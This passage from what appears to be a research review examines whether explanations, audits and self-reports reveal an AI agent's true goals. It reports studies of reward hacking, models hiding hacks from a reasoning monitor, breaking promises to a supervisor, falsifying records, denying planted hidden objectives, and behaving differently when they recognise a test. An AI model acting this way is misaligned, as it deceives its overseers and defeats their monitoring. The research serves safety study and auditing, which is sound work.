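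The disagreement is mostly about particular kinds of explanation. Reward bars did well in tests where the designers had named the components in advance and the questions used the same names as the chart, so participants only had to compare the lengths of two labelled bars. Towers and colleagues didn't test bars of this kind, which would have made their task trivial, because an agent rewarded only for dots would have had one bar labelled "dots". The task is much harder when nobody has named the components. In the Obj-Disco test with four possible objectives, for example, the same formula implies that only about 20% of people knew the answer.

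All the multiple-choice tests also included the right answer. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), for instance, people choose which of three agents a summary describes. They can succeed by ruling out the other two, as people could when they saw negative rewards in a forecast. Someone checking a real agent may not have its goal on their list, in which case ruling out alternatives will lead them to a wrong answer that they may be confident in.

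### Noticing a goal that nobody listed

Noticing an unexpected goal is harder than identifying one from a list, because the observer has to think of the possibility first. Chen and colleagues argue that people generally can't track subtle changes across thousands of answers from a language model well enough to list everything its training encouraged.

Some results suggest that explanations can help people notice when an agent relies on unexpected cues. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested people on a Breakout agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen by the researchers. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of people thought the agent mainly used the ball. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. However, the maps directly highlighted those pixels, and people can know what an agent looks at without knowing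 its goal. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. According to Huber and colleagues, altered images helped them do so, but the participants knew from the start that one agent had a flaw.

*ASQ-IT* (2023) comes closer to testing for a hidden goal. The researchers built driving agents that drove normally until a particular event, then switched to a different policy. One began to favour the top lane, and another tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen students looked for the event that caused the switch, using either HIGHLIGHTS videos or an interactive tool. For the agent that caused crashes, they first watched two videos that included the event and the change in behaviour, so they knew there was something to find, which a principal would not know. *Interactive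 Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of the work, reports that eight of these students used the tool and five used HIGHLIGHTS.

The strongest evidence that this knowledge matters comes from image classifiers rather than agents. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on such cues. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped the uninformed group detect the problem. Only one kind helped the informed group, and only when the cue was visible. That method measures how much a classifier depends on a concept, but someone has to name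 the concept first.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared faulty and normal classifiers' explanations for images without the irrelevant cue, and couldn't reliably tell them apart. The same problem could affect agents. If the parcel robot valued blocking fire exits, charts of its reasons at ordinary junctions might still look normal.

One result from the tank game suggests how often people notice an oddity in an agent without knowing what to look for. The agent expected large penalties for harming its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned to expect these penalties while exploring at random, when it sometimes did attack friends, and they no longer matched its behaviour. The reward bars showed the exaggerated penalties. After each decision, the researchers asked participants about any misbehaviour they had seen, but did not mention this problem. About half of the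 124 participants saw the bars, and eight of them described it, or roughly one in eight of those who could have noticed. The problem was an error in what the agent expected, not an unwanted goal, so this is only indirect evidence that people can identify an agent's goal.

Researchers could test whether people can spot an unwanted goal by planting one in a copy of the parcel robot and showing its principal the usual charts. They should ask what the robot is trying to do before offering any list of answers, and include some unaltered robots to find out how often people report a hidden goal that isn't there.

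## Does an extracted goal predict behaviour in new situations?

Suppose the parcel robot's principal reads its weights correctly, approves of them and moves the robot to a new building. The weights should predict the robot's choices there if they are its goal, but may not if they only summarise the routes it took in the first building. Both explanations fit the old routes equally well, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing whether the weights predict behaviour in situations that the extraction didn't use.

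### The early experiments

Experiments in 2021 and 2022 made this problem well known. In one, the training levels had a coin at the end, so a reward function inferred from them could have put all the weight on the coin, all of it on the end of the level, or any split between the two.

Shah and colleagues added several more cases. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards. In another test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still find its way around obstacles but used this skill for the wrong purpose.

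Another agent gained points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An observer who had seen only the short episodes couldn't have known whether it always wanted shields or wanted them only when monsters were present. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost as well as agents trained on 200-step episodes.

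The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns before solving an arithmetic problem. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent does well at that goal there, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. On this definition, an agent can be consistent with one goal in training and another in use, so a goal extracted from training implies nothing about how the agent will behave later. Predicting that requires further evidence, either from inside the agent or about how it developed.

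### Agents with one or two goals in their past

In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined the inside of a network that had learned to solve mazes and found circuits behind its motivations. Brown and Young (2026), who mention this work in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead whether the goals an agent had trained on would predict what it pursued later.

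The agents were small neural networks trained to find an object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step lost 0.1 points. The objects were red, blue or black, and each was a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, one of the eight in red or black. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108.

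This training never required an agent to choose between two goals. In the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They used 24 objects, including some in a new colour and two new shapes, and ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. They recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either.

Most agents had a fairly consistent ranking of the objects. Elo scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, where the agent's choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This figure comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

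The result is good evidence that the agents had stable rankings. But the held-back pairs came from the same kind of maze as the pairs used for fitting, and they contained no new colours or shapes. High accuracy on the held-back pairs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in a different kind of situation. The same caution applies to utilities fitted to language models.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One of the exceptions was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

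Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, which limited how much it came to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A researcher who watched these two agents in mazes containing only a red cross would extract the same goal from both.

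### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ that marks its colour and shape, out of ten possible features.
2. Give the agent ten hidden numbers, w, and set the value of an object at v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, controls how strongly training on one feature affects the value of that feature and the others.
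3. Convert values into choices with the Boltzmann rule, treating "reaches neither object" as an option worth 0.
4. Simulate the first stage of training by repeatedly adjusting w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is a bonus for randomness that is largest when p is 0.5.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
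6. Use the final w to predict the agent's choice for every pair of objects.

The researchers fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to make the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. These add up to 57 numbers for all 298 agents together, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million.

If there is only one object in the training maze, the adjustments in step 4 stop when the goal is worth 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and means that the simulated agent would reach its goal about 81% of the time. Brown and Young show that the new hidden numbers are then

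new w = old w + Sᵀφ × (1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

where v is the goal's value before this stage and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in Sᵀφ. This is a projection. It makes the smallest change to w that raises the goal's value to 1/τ.

Suppose that 1/τ is 2, that w starts at zero, and that S doubles the effect of crosses and leaves red and diamonds as they are, with no influence between features. For a red cross, Sᵀφ has an entry of 1 for red and 2 for cross, so the sum of squares is 5. Training has to raise the value by 2, so w becomes 2/5 of each entry, which is 0.4 for red and 0.8 for cross. Applying S again gives the values in the first row:

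| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The first two agents both value a red cross at 2, so they are equally good at reaching one. The first agent values a blue cross 1.2 more than a red ring, while the second values the ring 0.4 more than the cross. When they have to choose between these two objects and reach one of them, the first agent goes to the cross 77% of the time and the second 40%. The second agent values crosses less because red was already worth 1 when it started training on the red cross, which left only half as much value to add. Reversing the order of the two stages doubles the value of a cross.

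Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives, using a measure of prediction error that is zero for perfect predictions:

| Model | Error on held-back training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Values for pairs of features, no influence between features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
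| No influence between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column of errors is more impressive, because the model had never been given an agent with two past goals. Predictions from the last stage alone were much worse, so early goals clearly matter. The order of the stages mattered much less overall, though it made a large difference for some pairs of goals.

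The lowest error any set of scores can achieve on the full data is 0.092, which comes from fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices. Latent policy gradients give an error of 0.151, so they achieve about 79% of the possible improvement over assuming equal chances. They correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers ignored the runs in which the agent reached neither object.

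These results come from one kind of network and one learning algorithm in one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed, so they couldn't measure how often the same history leads to different goals. They argue that the large number of similar histories partly makes up for this. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes. It would suit the parcel robot less well if, for instance, breakage mattered only for parcels that arrive on time.

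### Pleasing the grader or doing what developers want

In language models, the goal of doing what the developers intend is especially hard to separate from the goal of doing whatever the model believes will score well with its grader, the automated process that marks its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both goals lead to the same answers, and a reward inferred by IR3 or the Alignment Auditor would fit either one.

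Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

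gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how any model responded, so the copies can't simply be imitating behaviour they read about.

An earlier version of the test failed because it changed a model's beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree with EU law, and adopted the style. The later version rules out this explanation by making the model believe that the two parties disagree.

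To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

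A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both models had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

The researchers then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. This is how often it broke the promise:

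| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The copy of the late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. Anyone who tested only that copy would have extracted a strong preference for honesty. The other copy, which differed only in the documents it had read, shows that this preference depended heavily on what the model thought would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify records. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version also sided with the grader over users, leadership and EU law more than the early version did, while its choices among those three changed comparatively little.

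The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the models reliably used what they had read. The test also can't show where approval belongs in a model's goal tree, because a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being retrained would respond in the same way under supervision but might behave very differently without it.

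*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the same approach to study why models game their tasks. It reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. A model following a crude habit would not respond to these beliefs.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

If researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check whether an investigator finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour through demonstrations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. Using every combination produced 56 models.

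The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
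| Many answers with the first words already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The technique of having the model write the user's side of a conversation comes from an earlier audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). This technique and the other two successful tools helped only when another language model generated many varied prompts. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, it did no better with these tools than with chat alone.

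Some behaviours were easy to find because they showed up in ordinary answers. Using chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the tendency to defer in 41. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers plant.

An audit's success also depends on how researchers plant the goals. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. It helped much less on models trained on demonstrations, and the benefit largely disappeared with the more effective method of training models not to confess. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easier models trained on documents and little with the rest. A goal that a model picks up by itself during reinforcement learning doesn't come with thousands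 of documents describing it, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well such audits would work on real models.

### What models report about themselves

A model may not answer honestly when asked what it wants, although asking would be much easier than extracting its goals. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 objectives in its instructions and told it to keep them secret. In one task, it had to book visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though these were far more expensive. When the researchers asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the model always denied having one.

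Li and colleagues then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and it replied honestly whenever the user asked whether its answer was true. After this training, it admitted to its hidden objectives almost every time and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

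This is encouraging because the training examples had nothing to do with hidden objectives. But the model's objective was written in its instructions, so the model only had to be willing to repeat it. An agent whose goal comes from training has no such text to read. If the agent that collected too many shields had been able to talk, it might have sincerely reported that it wanted apples.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not solve the problem, because the reasoning can be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that this happened at rates from 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The more capable models of the time did better on that test, but training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

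Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The process that rewarded the model had access to the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46.

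In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from that process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. A researcher who extracted the model's goals from what it wrote in that other run would have concluded that it was becoming less inclined to take shortcuts, when it was actually taking more of them.

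A model's internal activity sometimes reveals information that is missing from its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an example that Anthropic found in the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5% of the episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

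### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in preference questions, planted scenarios and interviews if it recognises them as tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models working out that someone was checking whether they would side with the grader. One decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

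An extracted goal can correctly predict choices that were held back from the extraction and still fail in a new situation. Suppose a parcel robot protects parcels only where a camera can see it, and every test corridor has a camera. Its choices would imply a high weight on avoiding breakage, and this weight would correctly predict its choices in other corridors with cameras. In a building without cameras, the robot would take a shorter route and break more parcels. Further tests in corridors with cameras would make the researcher more confident in the wrong weight.

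The researcher needs test corridors where the robot believes that nobody is watching. Creating that belief in a language model is harder than removing a camera, because a model told in its prompt that nobody is watching may suspect a test. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training instead of in the prompt. They are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.
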